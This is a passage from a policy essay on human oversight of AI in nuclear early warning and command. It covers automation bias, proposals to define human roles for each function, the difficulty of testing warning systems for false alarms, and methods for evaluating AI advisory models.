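Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might agree on human involvement in early warning, because both want to avoid an accidental war. Such an agreement would protect the job Petrov did and require little change from the United States, which already works this way. But a rule that only requires a person to be present would not solve automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best remedies make people check a machine's output independently. A warning center could do this by having one officer assess the raw sensor data before seeing the software's conclusion.

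Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to define human oversight for each function. Governments could, for example, allow AI to detect launches and sort data but require a person to declare an attack and approve the list of strike options. This would remove much of the vagueness in existing pledges. Agreement would be difficult, though. Su and colleagues point out that the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications covers everything from warning to directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. A limit with the same wording might therefore apply to different systems in each country.

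They also call for reliability tests, supported by safety standards and oversight. A warning system would be hard to test in ordinary operation. To be 95 percent confident that it gives a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Recorded or simulated data could speed this up, but the result would then depend on how realistic the data were. A certificate would also make officers trust a system more, whether or not the trust was warranted. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

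Advisory models are easier to test, since an evaluator can ask them the same question thousands of times. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options, changing the country the model advises, and checking whether it would recommend an option not on the list. They also want evaluators to test the complete system officials would use, with its own instructions and documents, because it may behave differently from the basic model. A government could do all this without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and could refuse to let a model rank nuclear options if its advice changed from one run to the next.
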